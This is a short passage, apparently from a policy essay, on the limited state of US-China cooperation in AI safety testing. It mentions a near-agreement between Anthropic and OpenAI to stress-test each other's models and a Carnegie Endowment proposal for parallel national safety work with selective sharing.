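The joint work so far consists mostly of recommendations. American and Chinese engineers do not appear to have built a public tool together for checking compliance with AI agreements, and there appears to be no public record of the two governments jointly testing a model. A Chinese report summarised by AI Safety in China criticises cross-border tests of the most advanced systems for including only a small group of countries. Joint testing is difficult even for two American companies. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,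 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a less demanding approach called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would do its own safety work and share selected warnings and good practice, using government talks for sensitive subjects and unofficial dialogues for the rest. This requires little trust and exposes few secrets, but it would pass on less tacit knowledge than joint work.
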